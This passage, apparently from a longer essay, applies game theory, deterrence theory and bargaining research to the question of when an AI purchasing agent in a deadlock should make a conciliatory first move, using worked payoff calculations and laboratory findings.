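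A whole population can be stuck in the same way. Axelrod proved that when everyone else always defects, a single player can do no better than to defect too, however long the relationships last. Reciprocators can do better than the defectors if they arrive in a group. When *w* is 0.9, two constant defectors expect 10 points each from their dealings. A tit-for-tat player expects 9 from a defector, because it loses a point on the first move, and 30 from another tit-for-tat player. It does better than the defectors if more than one in 21 of its dealings are with other tit-for-tat players. This is encouraging for an agent that meets many new firms, because it loses little when an opening fails and gains much more when one succeeds. But the calculation assumes a fresh start with each counterpart. If the pump maker's agent declared that the past two weeks no longer counted and sent its forecast,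 it would be making an unearned concession.

Osgood would accept this readily, but a strict advocate of reciprocity has to wait for the other side. Generous tit for tat is a compromise. When two agents using it are both defecting, each has a one-in-three chance of cooperating on the next round, so it takes 1.8 rounds on average for at least one of them to make a friendly move. That move is unilateral and conciliatory, but unlike Osgood's it is random, unannounced and as large as any other. Generous tit for tat has an advantage over Osgood's rule of persistence because the formula shows how often an agent can make such moves before a counterpart does better by exploiting them.

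Win-stay, lose-shift is another rule that can end mutual defection. Rossetti and Hilbe describe it as cooperating if both players made the same choice in the last round and defecting if they made different ones. If two players using it both defect, they will both cooperate in the next round. Against a constant defector, however, it cooperates every second round and averages only half a point per round. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that win-stay, lose-shift outperforms generous tit for tat but has this weakness. A rule that can end a deadlock with a willing counterpart will sometimes waste a concession on an unwilling one, and whether that risk is worth taking depends on how likely the counterpart is to reciprocate.

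### Reruns and longer memories

Later work has weakened the case for tit for tat as a universal answer. In *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) reanalysed data from the first tournament and some newer results, and concluded that the rule's success depended on how Axelrod designed the contest, what counted as winning and which payoffs he chose.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving 1980s code for the entries running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63 per cent of the runs. A program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31 per cent, so with different luck it might have become the famous strategy. It mostly behaves like tit for tat, but it makes some unearned concessions to escape from mutual defection and alternating retaliation.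 Every 25 moves, it checks how often its opponent has cooperated, and it switches to constant defection if the opponent seems random or hostile.

The original field suited tit for tat. Entrants knew that it had won the first tournament, and many had written programs to get along with it, so players cooperated 75 per cent of the time. When Knight and colleagues added a 1 per cent chance that any move would be flipped, Borufsen's program came tenth, ahead of tit for tat, and the winner cooperated slightly less often than the average entrant. When they instead added more recent strategies and left out the noise, the top four were, in order, a variant of generous tit for tat, Borufsen's program, generous tit for tat with a forgiveness rate of about one third, and tit for tat.

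They also held a tournament of 272 strategies, in which most of the leaders were programs trained by machine learning. These cooperated with one another and appeared to exploit weaker entries. Borufsen's program came 16th, the highest of the original entries. Drawing a single lesson from these rankings is hard because each depends on which other strategies entered. But they suggest that an agent in a mixed and error-prone market needs to remember more than the last move.

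Theoretical work on longer memories supports the same conclusion. In Glynatsi and colleagues' analysis, a player that counts defections over the last *n* rounds can sustain cooperation if each defection lowers its chance of cooperating by *c*/(*nb*), where *c* is the cost of cooperating and *b* is the benefit to the other side. If *c* is half of *b*, a player that remembers one round must cooperate no more than half the time after a defection. One that remembers ten rounds can still cooperate 95 per cent of the time after a single defection, although it keeps to that lower rate for ten rounds. The total punishment is the same, but spreading it over ten rounds makes a single lost file much less likely to start a feud.

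*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* (2025) likewise finds that long-memory strategies evolve to promote cooperation more effectively than short-memory ones. In *Evolutionary dynamics under coordinated reciprocity*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a simple long-memory rule that keeps a running tally of how often the two players have acted alike and cooperates once the tally passes a threshold. It outperformed a range of strategies that looked back only one or two rounds. A player can also try to infer what sort of counterpart it faces. The player in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* updates its beliefs about its partner after each encounter, and often identifies a selfish one within a few interactions.

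An agent also needs to be more forgiving when it deals with several counterparts at once. Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues (2018), in *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity*, found that when a player's experience in one relationship affects its behaviour in another, cooperation is harder to sustain and players must forgive more. A purchasing agent would have this problem if one bad deal made it more suspicious of every firm.

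Too much forgiveness, however, can slowly undermine a cooperative population. When everyone cooperates, a program that would retaliate earns the same as one that never would, so the unconditional cooperators can spread. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, finds that cooperation typically collapses because reciprocators drift into leniency and defectors then take over. In Nowak's simulations, large populations with a steady supply of new strategies resisted this drift, and strategies that remembered two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in all the games tested, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken.

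The same drift could affect an AI agent whose developer tunes it on friendly counterparts. Its results would look no worse as it became less ready to retaliate, so the developer might not notice the change until the agent met a predatory counterpart.

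## The case for holding firm

Osgood and Axelrod would both have the agent give something away before it knows what the counterpart wants. An advocate of holding firm would have the pump maker's agent withhold its forecast and keep its claim to first delivery until the lift maker's agent has shown its intentions by giving something up. The agent can still be polite, and it can still trade one forecast for another, as long as it doesn't hand over its own first.

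### How a predatory counterpart reads a concession

The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the main argument for firmness in 1976, and scholars now call it the deterrence model. It has four steps:

1. The counterpart wants more than it is currently asking for.
2. It knows that the mover is no threat, so it is not acting out of fear.
3. It therefore takes an unearned concession as proof that pressure works.
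4. It presses harder, and does not believe the mover when the mover finally refuses.

Glaser (1992), in *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, writes that the model also assumes that the two sides have few interests in common and that giving way on one issue damages credibility on the others.

Suppose the lift maker's agent receives the forecast after two weeks of silence. It concludes that its silence led to this concession, so it stays silent and demands first delivery as well. The pump maker's agent warns that it will order alone, but the lift maker's agent waits for another concession. Both firms lose the discount because the first concession caused the breakdown it was meant to prevent.

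Jervis contrasted the deterrence model with the spiral model, in which two sides with fairly minor differences each mistake the other's precautions for hostility. Threats and refusals then seem to confirm that belief. Osgood's account of the arms race is a version of the spiral model. As the MIT OpenCourseWare handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* explains, the two models imply opposite policies: conciliation is safer in a spiral, but firmness is safer against an aggressor.

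The choice between them depends on the opponent's motives. In *War and Misperception*, Jervis (1988) described the quarrel between the two camps as less about rival theories than about what particular states intend, and an earlier article of his traced it to "differing perceptions of Soviet intentions" and not to different values or methods. But the pump maker's agent cannot read its counterpart's intentions from a deadlock. Even a clear pattern of rising hostility would not reveal them, because hostility can also rise when two sides understand each other well and want incompatible things, as Jervis thought the United States and Japan did in the 1930s. Governments have sometimes asked an adversary what it wants, but a predatory counterpart has good reason to give the same answer as a frightened one.

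The first two steps are the weakest if Jervis is right that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders assume that everyone can see their peaceful aims, and they notice threats more readily than cooperative acts, which are seldom dramatic. Jervis recalls the American official Richard Perle, who argued for building up arms whenever Soviet intentions were in doubt, since being wrong would only waste money. His argument ignores how a frightened opponent would respond to the arms. The pump maker's agent would make a similar mistake if it treated withholding its forecast as harmless, because a suspicious lift maker will count each withheld forecast as further evidence of a trick.

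The third step depends on how the counterpart sees its own demands. According to an MIT OpenCourseWare handout, standing firm is more dangerous against a state that sincerely believes its claims are legitimate. If the lift maker thinks it should go first because it buys more motors, it may see first delivery as what it was owed and infer nothing about the forecast. According to the same handout, strong states are riskier to appease because they are more likely to think their threats won whatever they receive.

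Glaser argues that both models overlook states that are both greedy and insecure. The lift maker might likewise fear that the pump maker will book the lift maker's busy weeks, while also hoping to book the pump maker's. A concession would then encourage its greed, and a refusal would increase its fear.

### What onlookers learn from a concession

Yielding can hurt an agent even if the counterpart never asks for more, because others may be watching. Jervis cites the economist Reinhard Selten's example of a chain store that starts a price war against a small rival. The price war loses money, but it may pay for itself if it discourages other rivals. A purchasing agent that deals with hundreds of firms is in a similar position.

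*The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building* (Tingley and Walter, 2011) tested this reasoning in a laboratory game. Each defender faced a series of four or eight challengers, who could see how the defender had treated earlier ones. A challenger could enter or stay out, and the defender could fight an entry or back down. One defender in three earned more by fighting than by backing down. The other, "weak" defenders earned 160 points for backing down, 70 for fighting, and 300 if the challenger stayed out. A weak defender therefore gave up 90 points by fighting an entry and gained 140 for each later challenger this deterred.

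In Tingley and Walter's laboratory game, challengers who had seen a defender back down were significantly more likely to enter, so a reputation for toughness was worth having. But weak defenders kept fighting until the second-to-last challenger, well after fighting had stopped being worthwhile. In a version with no later challengers, they fought only 8 per cent of the time. Tingley and Walter caution that students may not behave like state leaders. Their game also gave every challenger an accurate record of the defender's past, which a firm choosing whether to press the pump maker would rarely have.

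Researchers disagree about whether such reputations matter between states. The political scientist Daryl Press studied how German leaders judged British and French threats in the 1930s. He found that they believed the threats when the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted toward Germany, regardless of whether Britain and France had kept earlier promises. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* quotes Press's observation that leaders who ignore their enemy's record still assume that the enemy is studying theirs. If Press is right, an agent that holds firm may be making sacrifices for a reputation that its counterparts ignore.

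Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015), in *Revisiting Reputation*, answer that Press looked at the wrong moment. By the time a crisis starts, leaders have already used the opponent's record to estimate how much it cares about the issue, so they talk about newer information. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands, for example, its foreign minister concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight. A study of the crisis that followed would have missed that inference.

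Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo examined which countries faced new challenges, using records of 2,332 militarized incidents from 1816 to 2001. They allowed for military strength, alliances and how often each country got into disputes. A country that had yielded without fighting in the previous year was more than twice as likely to face a challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. When they excluded challenges from the country it had yielded to, the increase was about 60 per cent, so other countries seem to have taken note.

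However, the effect was much narrower than the deterrence model assumes. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. Yielding over something else had a far smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. By analogy, a pump maker that gives up first delivery should expect the next firm to ask for the same, but has less reason to worry about its prices.

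Opinion has since shifted toward the view that reputation matters. Jervis, Yarhi-Milo and Casler, in *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), see recent books as a step toward consensus on this, though Yarhi-Milo was hardly a neutral judge. But leaders can still sacrifice too much for reputation. Jervis found it striking how little either superpower suffered from Cold War retreats that it considered dangerous. Fighting can also damage the reputation it is supposed to protect. *Dovish Reputation Theory* argues that a war can leave a country weary, and that foreign governments notice and expect it to be less resolute next time.

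The statistical evidence also covers only one kind of concession, backing down in a militarized dispute. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo counted these cases because onlookers could draw a clear lesson from them, and excluded compromises because those could reflect well or badly on either side. Their result is a strong reason not to drop a claim right after a threat, but much weaker evidence against sending a forecast that nobody has demanded.

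### Bargaining over a fixed sum

The two purchasing agents could both gain by exchanging forecasts, but they must also divide some costs. Suppose the supplier charges a single fee of $20,000 to set up the joint order. The lift maker must pay every dollar that the pump maker avoids paying.

Negotiators enter this kind of bargaining with an aspiration, a result they think they can get, and adjust it as they learn about the other side. If the pump maker's agent opens by offering to pay $12,000, a lift maker that would have settled for an equal split has a reason to hope for better. According to level-of-aspiration theory, a tough opening makes the other side expect less. An early concession therefore makes the likely agreements worse for the side that made it.

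The evidence supports holding firm fairly well when the sum is fixed. *Being tough or being nice* (Hüffmeier, Freund and colleagues, 2014) combined 34 studies of such bargaining and found that hard strategies brought better economic results, while soft ones brought better relations and feelings. Even a friendly tone may cost money. In a laboratory negotiation over an antique sugar bowl, warm and friendly buyers paid about 15 per cent more (Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 2022).

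But toughness also loses deals. *The Power and Peril of First Offers in Negotiations*, another analysis of many studies, found that ambitious first offers improved the value of agreements by 1.14 standard deviations, a large effect. They also led to more impasses and left recipients less satisfied. In follow-up experiments, anger accounted for both drawbacks.

When the sum in dispute is small compared with the value of the deal, holding firm is worthwhile only if it rarely leads to an impasse. The joint order saves the pump maker $40,000 in its first year. The pump maker keeps $28,000 of that if its agent offers to pay $12,000 of the fee, or $32,000 if the agent insists on paying only $8,000 and the counterpart accepts. If the $12,000 offer is certain to succeed, insisting on $8,000 is better only if it succeeds more than 87.5 per cent of the time.

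### The advantage of being unable to yield

A firm negotiator has to convince the other side that it will not give in later. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that it can do this by removing its own option to give in. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so the enemy no longer gains by frightening it and must decide what to do about an opponent that is certain to resist. Borrowing a legal term, Schelling said that the advantage often goes to the side that leaves the other the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision.

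The pump maker could do this by paying a large non-refundable deposit for extra staff for the day the first motors arrive. It would then lose more by giving up first delivery than the joint order is worth. If the lift maker knows this, it has to choose between going second and having no joint order. It will probably go second, so the pump maker gains by making one of its own options worse.

The commitment works only if the lift maker learns of it in time and is still free to yield. With the payoffs given earlier for Chicken, if only one driver commits, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1, but if both commit, they crash and get 0. Suppose that two uncommitted drivers would both swerve and get 3 each. Committing then has a higher average payoff than not committing as long as the chance that the other driver has already committed is below two in three. Both drivers are therefore strongly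 tempted to commit even when a crash is quite likely.

Jervis makes the same point about nuclear crises. If both sides consider war the worst outcome and keep control of their forces, either can back down at the last minute. War becomes unavoidable when one or both have committed themselves irrevocably, wrongly expecting the other to retreat. A later section discusses whether AI agents can commit themselves more firmly than people.

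*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment based on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. Responders who could commit in advance to rejecting proposals used this to their advantage, but less than theory predicted.

Schelling also drew a lesson about the other side's options from the Greek general Xenophon. To deter an attack, Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine. When he had to attack a hill himself, he left its defenders a way to escape. An agent that commits to first delivery should likewise leave its counterpart something acceptable to choose, such as a guaranteed date for the second delivery.

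### Whether firmness deters or provokes

The deterrence model predicts that people will back away from an aggressive partner, while the spiral model predicts that they will arm themselves or strike back. Benard, Berg and Mize, in *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior*, ran two experiments that measured these responses separately. Students played 35 rounds with computer-controlled partners they believed were other students. In each round, a player could challenge, claiming the whole 50-point prize, or defer. If both deferred, each got 15 points. If both challenged, one won the 50 points and the other lost 100, so evenly matched players lost an average of 25 points each when they fought.

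Players could also spend points to arm themselves for one round, which improved their chance of winning a fight. Arming required 75 or 25 points in the first experiment (109 students analyzed) and 25 or 10 points in the second (83 students). The table gives the estimated chance that a student would challenge a partner, given what that partner did to them when they last met.

| Price of arming | Partner had deferred | Partner had challenged |
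|---|---|---|
| 75 points | 58% | 46% |
| 25 points, first experiment | 73% | 70% |
| 25 points, second experiment | 60% | 55% |
| 10 points | 85% | 70% |

Aggression deterred challenges when arming was expensive and when it was cheap (10 points), but it made no statistically significant difference at the middle price of 25 points. Benard and colleagues had expected aggression to provoke retaliation when arming was cheap, but it did not increase challenges at any price. The result at 10 points owed more to how students treated deferential partners, whom they became especially willing to exploit, as an advocate of firmness would fear.

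However, students sometimes armed in response to aggression. In the second experiment, when arming cost 25 points, they armed 37 per cent of the time against partners who had challenged them and 26 per cent of the time against those who had deferred. At 10 points, they armed slightly less often against aggressive partners. The 25-point result looks like the first stage of a spiral, in which a firm policy prevents an attack but also makes the other side prepare for one. For example, a lift maker that backs off from a tough pump maker may still start looking for a second supplier.

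The experiment probably understates how often people retaliate because, as Benard and colleagues note, a game about points may not arouse much moral outrage. It also tested something harsher than holding firm, since an aggressive partner tried to take the whole prize, while the pump maker's agent would only withhold a forecast. Withholding may provoke less retaliation, but it may also be a weaker deterrent.

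### Moves that leave bargaining strength intact

Advocates of firmness have much less reason to object to a friendly move that gives the other side nothing it can use to demand more. MIT OpenCourseWare suggests asking whether a concession adds to the recipient's power. If it does, even a counterpart with modest aims may expand them, because it can now take what it couldn't before. The pump maker's forecast for May adds to the lift maker's power by revealing which week to book, but the results of an independent motor test do not.

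Some moves can reassure the other side without weakening the mover. In military strategy, Glaser observes that a purely defensive posture has most of the features of a cooperative policy, even when only one side adopts it. Similarly, the pump maker could give the supplier a binding limit on how much capacity it may book, set slightly above its own needs. The lift maker would no longer have to fear losing its busy weeks to the pump maker, and the pump maker could still buy every motor it needs.

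Jervis wanted policies that would not fail disastrously if the guess about the opponent was wrong, and he thought they would have to combine firmness with reassurance. He admitted that neither governments nor scholars had fully worked out how to do this. The limit on bookings is a modest attempt at such a policy. It gives the lift maker a reason to share its forecast if it is frightened, and nothing that helps it take more if it is predatory. As with any concession, the pump maker's agent should offer the limit before any threat, and the agent should keep its claim to first delivery.

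## How much to risk on a first move, and what it can reveal

An agent in a deadlock has to decide whether to try a friendly move on one particular counterpart. That depends on how much the agent would lose if the move failed, how much it would gain if the move worked, and how likely the counterpart is to reciprocate. The agent doesn't need to know whether Osgood or Jervis is right about rivals in general.

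### The price of one attempt

Suppose the two purchasing agents face the usual Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and have withheld their forecasts on every order, earning 1 point each time. The pump maker's agent now sends its forecast on the next two orders. Sending it once would not be enough, because an agent playing tit for tat would not send its own forecast until the second order. If the pump maker's agent had gone back to withholding by then, the two would take turns exploiting each other.

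If the lift maker's agent plays tit for tat, the attempt loses 1 point and then gains 2 an order, as before. If the lift maker's agent always withholds, the attempt loses 1 point on each of the two orders, and then the pump maker's agent gives up. With a continuation probability of *w*, the expected totals are:

- Counterpart plays tit for tat: −1 + 2*w* + 2*w*² + … = −1 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*)
- Counterpart always withholds: −1 − *w*

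Let *p* be the probability the agent assigns to the counterpart reciprocating. The attempt is worth making if *p* is above the break-even point of (1 − *w*²)/[*w*(3 − *w*)].

| Continuation probability | Gain if the counterpart reciprocates | Loss if it does not | Belief needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 37 | 1.95 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 7 | 1.8 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.33 | 100% |

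In a long relationship, then, the attempt can be worthwhile even if the agent is fairly sure it will fail. In a short one, the agent needs to be more confident that the counterpart will reciprocate, but has less reason to be. When *w* is 0.5, a calculating counterpart does better by defecting against tit for tat, so the agent needs to be 60 per cent confident that this counterpart reciprocates out of habit or principle.

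The figures are also low because each forecast risks so little. If every unanswered forecast lost the pump maker 10 points instead of 1, the agent would need to be 70 per cent sure of reciprocation even with *w* at 0.9.

An agent can often better estimate how a counterpart will respond, before risking anything, by finding out how it treated someone else. Bracht and Feltovich (2009), in *Whatever you say, your reputation precedes you*, tested this with a trust game in which players changed partners every round. An investor could keep 2 points or hand them to an allocator, who either split the proceeds, leaving each with 4, or kept all 8. Investing was worthwhile only if the chance of a split was above one half. Cooperation rose substantially when investors could see what the allocator had done the last time someone invested, but hardly changed when they saw only a message about what the allocator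 intended to do.

Seeing the allocator's last action stopped helping in the final round, when allocators knew that nobody would later see what they did. Some of them had evidently behaved well only to protect their record, so a good record is weaker evidence of how a counterpart will behave in a deal that no one else will hear about.

### What a concession tells the other side

The lift maker's agent has the same problem in reverse, because it doesn't know whether the pump maker's agent wants to cooperate or is setting up a betrayal. Suppose lasting cooperation is worth 10 to a sincere mover, while an exploiter wants only to win the other side's trust and betray it once, which is worth 4. A mover that gives up 2 could be either type, since an exploiter would still come out ahead. If the mover gives up 6, an exploiter would lose 2 overall, while a sincere mover would still gain 4. The lift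 maker's agent can therefore tell the two apart if the concession requires giving up anything between 4 and 10.

This assumes the concession is certain to win trust. If the chance is only 50 per cent, both prizes are worth half as much in expectation, and the range falls to between 2 and 5. A mover that doubts its counterpart can therefore convince it with a smaller concession, but only if the counterpart knows how doubtful the mover was.

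The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of reassurance on this logic in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). His central result is that trustworthy parties can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. Yoder and Haynes set out a two-round version of his model in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020) and tested it in a laboratory.

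Each player in this model is either benign, with the payoffs of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Players know their own type but not the other's, and "trust" is the probability a player assigns to the other being benign. They choose simultaneously, see the result, and then play a second round. The first-round payoffs are the second-round payoffs multiplied by α, so an α of 0.2 makes the first round worth a fifth as much as the second. Both types lose the same amount from being exploited, but a player that cooperates also gives up the chance to exploit the other, which only a hostile player wants to do.

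Yoder and Haynes illustrate the model with simple payoffs. Mutual defection is worth 0 and being exploited is worth −1. A benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, and a hostile player has these two payoffs swapped. In a single round, a benign player should cooperate only if its trust is above one half. Below that level, the players need the first round to learn about each other.

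Whether the first round reveals anything depends on its stake, α. A hostile player that pretends to be benign gives up α in the first round, whatever the other does, and gains 2 in the second if the other is benign. If trust is *t*, pretending is worthwhile when α is below 2*t*. A benign player that cooperates in the first round loses α if the other is hostile. If the other is benign, it gains α and also secures 2 in the second round. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile when α(1 − 2*t*) is below 2*t*. The table gives the resulting limits on α.

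| Trust | Smallest α that deters pretence | Largest α that a benign player will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

There is always some first step that works, and Kydd concluded that benign states can cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". But the range of steps that work shrinks almost to nothing as trust falls. With trust at 0.1, the first step has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the main deal. Hostile players will sometimes make a smaller one too, and nobody will make a larger one. Offensive realists, who believe that states have to assume the worst of one another, call this a Goldilocks problem and doubt that real governments can solve it. A purchasing agent would have to choose a step within the same narrow range while guessing at both the counterpart's payoffs and its trust.

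Yoder and Haynes recruited 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, for their test. A computer assigned each player a type and told both players the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds. It also varied α between 0.2 and 2.

The players' behaviour moved in the direction Kydd predicted. When α was 0.2, benign players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves, which is not much better than chance, since about half of all players were benign. When α was 2, they made nearly 85 per cent. Pairs of benign players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first round's stakes had been intermediate.

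However, they cooperated far less than the model predicts. Benign pairs cooperated at best just over 40 per cent of the time across all levels of trust, and 54 per cent at the highest level. At the lowest level, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even with intermediate stakes. Benign players defected in 43 per cent of the first rounds in which they should have cooperated, and gave up money by doing so. For example, with trust at two thirds and α at 0.6, the expected payoff in the first round was 91 cents for cooperating and 65 cents for defecting. Players who defected when cooperation made sense guessed their counterpart's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

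A well-chosen concession can therefore fail even when the counterpart is friendly, and an agent should allow for this in its estimate of *p*. Yoder and Haynes caution that policymakers may be more rational than students. Their players also could not talk, but a purchasing agent can explain what it is doing.

### Cheaper ways to be believed

Kydd's players are unsure of each other's motives but agree on what counts as cooperation. But negotiators often don't know what the other side would see as cooperation. The pump maker's agent may not know whether the lift maker would prefer a forecast, an earlier date or a smaller share of the set-up fee. In *Offsetting Uncertainty*, Haynes and Yoder present a formal model in which this kind of uncertainty, when both sides have it, gives each a reason to be honest, because an exploiter that doesn't know what its target wants to hear cannot easily choose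 a lie that will work. In *Mutual Uncertainty and Credible Communication*, Yoder and Haynes designed an experiment to test this idea. If the idea holds, misplaced suspicion would be much easier to overcome.

Words alone can also be believable when the parties disagree about two issues. Trager's *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy* (2010) models a state that can tell its opponent which of two issues it would fight over. In one example, the opponent starts out 60 per cent sure that the state would fight over the first issue. If the state says that only the first issue matters, the opponent becomes certain that it would fight over that issue, because the state has given up its claim on the second. If the state says that both matter, the opponent's confidence that the state would fight unless it got both rises only from 36 to 69 per cent, because states that care about neither issue say the same thing.

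Trager's model is about resolve, not goodwill. But it suggests that the pump maker's agent can make its demand for first delivery easier to believe by admitting that it doesn't mind paying more of the fee, instead of insisting on everything. That admission is also a small conciliatory move.

Even when a concession has to be a sacrifice for the giver, it need not be worth much to the recipient. *Inefficient Concessions and Mediation* compares concessions to the gifts in a model by the economist Colin Camerer, where each party can send a gift before deciding whether to form a partnership. Good partners send a gift above a certain threshold and poor ones send nothing. Even a wasteful gift can be useful, because what the giver gives up is what distinguishes good partners from poor ones.

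### What the reply teaches

The reply to a conciliatory move is evidence about the counterpart. Suppose the pump maker's agent thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the lift maker's agent is a conditional cooperator and a 0.7 chance that it is an exploiter. It expects conditional cooperators to return a favour 80 per cent of the time and exploiters 20 per cent. If the lift maker's agent returns the first favour, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

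(0.3 × 0.8)/(0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63.

A second return raises it to 0.87. If the lift maker's agent refuses the first time, the belief falls to

(0.3 × 0.2)/(0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.10.

Each return quadruples the odds that the counterpart is a conditional cooperator, and each refusal divides them by four. A refusal followed by a return therefore brings the agent's estimate back to 0.3.

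The agent can use these beliefs to decide when to stop. With *w* at 0.9, an attempt is worth making if the chance of reciprocation is above about 10 per cent, so an agent that starts at 0.3 should give up after roughly one refusal. An agent that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.2 after one refusal and 0.06 after two, so a second attempt is worth making but a third is not. For an agent that starts at 0.7, a third is also worth making. Osgood's advice to persist for a considerable period makes sense only for a mover that begins with a lot of trust or takes steps so small that even a remote chance of success justifies them.

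A refusal may also be weaker evidence of bad intent than it seems. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024) separates three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about the other side's preferences or capabilities, and misperception is an imperfect view of its actions. Misunderstanding is uncertainty about what the other side has seen or how much it now trusts you. The pump maker may receive no forecast because the lift maker's agent wants to exploit it, because that agent never received the pump maker's forecast, or because the agent's reply went missing.

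If one exchange in five fails in this way, conditional cooperators will seem to return 64 per cent of favours and exploiters 16 per cent. When no return arrives, the agent's belief that it faces a conditional cooperator falls from 0.3 to 0.16 instead of 0.10, but a return still raises it to 0.63. Lost messages therefore make a missing return less informative without weakening the evidence from a favour that arrives.

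Acemoglu and Wolitzky also find that misperceptions both sides know about eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap two well-meaning parties in permanent conflict. In their repeated model, such conflict can remain fairly likely even when errors become very rare. Before counting silence as a refusal, the pump maker's agent should therefore ask whether the lift maker's agent could open the file. Asking risks nothing and turns a private error into one that both sides know about.

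### When exploiters return small favours

The calculation above has a serious flaw, because it assumes that exploiters return favours 20 per cent of the time whatever the favour is worth. A patient exploiter would reliably return small favours if that led to a large one. Some models rule out such pretence. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's, for example, a bad player always acts aggressively, so a single friendly act proves good intentions. Kydd's model allows hostile players to pretend, and in laboratory experiments they often did when the first round was worth little.

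After five returned favours, an agent that uses the original rates will be 99.8 per cent sure that it is dealing with a conditional cooperator. If exploiters in fact return small favours as often as cooperators do, its confidence should still be 30 per cent. If exploiters return them slightly less often, say 70 per cent of the time, ten returns in a row provide about as much evidence as the agent assumed it got from one.

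An exploiter may also lose almost nothing by pretending to cooperate, because when two agents exchange favours of equal value, it gets back about as much as it gives. A long, pleasant exchange of small favours is therefore weak evidence about either side.

Wheeler saw this weakness in GRIT, where the temptation to cheat grows with each round. If a calculating, exploitative lift maker values future cooperation at $20,000, it won't misuse a forecast to make $5,000, but it will to make $25,000. The agent should therefore treat each reply as evidence only of how the counterpart will behave when the stakes are roughly the same size.

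### Limits on the loss

A stopping rule limits an agent's losses to a counterpart that never reciprocates. With *w* at 0.9, an agent that kept sending its forecast to a constant defector would lose 10 points on average, while one that gave up after two orders would lose 1.9. The rule also reduces how sure the agent must be of reciprocation before it begins, from 37 per cent to 10 per cent.

The same rule doesn't protect against a patient exploiter, which gives the agent no reason to stop until it has taken what it wanted. Only a cap on exposure helps. In the earlier example, the pump maker allowed its agent to risk $1,000 on any one step and $3,000 in all. Those limits hold even if all the agent's probability estimates are wrong, so the agent should not be free to raise them just because it has grown more confident in the counterpart. A higher cap is reasonable if the counterpart has already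 passed up a chance to take nearly that much. An agent that makes first moves toward many firms at once also needs a cap on its combined exposure, since small losses add up.

A cap can also make replies more informative. If the lift maker knows that no step will ever expose more than $1,000, it has no large sum to wait for, so if it means to exploit the pump maker, it may as well take the first $1,000 it can. The pump maker then learns of the lift maker's intentions by losing an amount it had already accepted it might lose.

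But caps conflict with costly signaling. If betrayal is worth 4 to an exploiter, a mover has to give up more than 4 to prove that it is sincere, and a cap of 2 forbids this. Three unreturned concessions of 2 would be enough in total, and an exploiter would be reluctant to make them, which is a reason for Osgood's persistence that he did not stress. However, three concessions of 2 expose the principal to the same loss as one concession of 6. They are also less convincing, because an exploiter that has already made two needs to give up only 2 more to gain 4. It would refuse to start only if it knew in advance that three were necessary.

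An agent can ease the conflict by making the main deal smaller. In Kydd's model, the size of the first step matters only relative to the second. With trust at 0.3 and the payoffs above, the first step must be worth at least 60 per cent of the second to deter a hostile player from pretending to be trustworthy. A $1,000 step can therefore test a counterpart for a second step of up to about $1,700, but not for a $30,000 forecast. The model has only two rounds, and a hostile player that expected a larger third round would have a new reason to wait. Even so, the model suggests that an agent should release the year's forecast in parts of similar size instead of following a few small favours with everything at once.

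The agent can also look for moves that require a large sacrifice only from an exploiter. Yoder and Haynes mention governments that invest in defensive weapons or join institutions that restrict what they can do. A state that plans to expand gives up much more by taking these steps than a state that doesn't. The binding limit on the pump maker's bookings works the same way, because it is a real sacrifice only if the pump maker planned to book the lift maker's busy weeks. The lift maker can rely on this only if the supplier confirms the limit and will enforce it.

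## How people responded to concessions in laboratory games

A cap limits what an agent can lose on a first move, but the agent must also estimate how likely the move is to work. Psychologists have gathered evidence on this since the 1950s by having volunteers play repeated games against a partner that followed a script. The volunteers usually believed the partner was another volunteer in a nearby room. If volunteers treated two scripted partners differently, the experimenter knew exactly how the partners had acted differently.

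### Partners that always cooperated

In 1960, the psychologist Leonard Solomon compared three scripted partners in the Prisoner's Dilemma. One always cooperated, one never did, and one matched what the volunteer did. Volunteers cooperated most with the matching partner, who also left the best impression, and cooperated little with either of the others.

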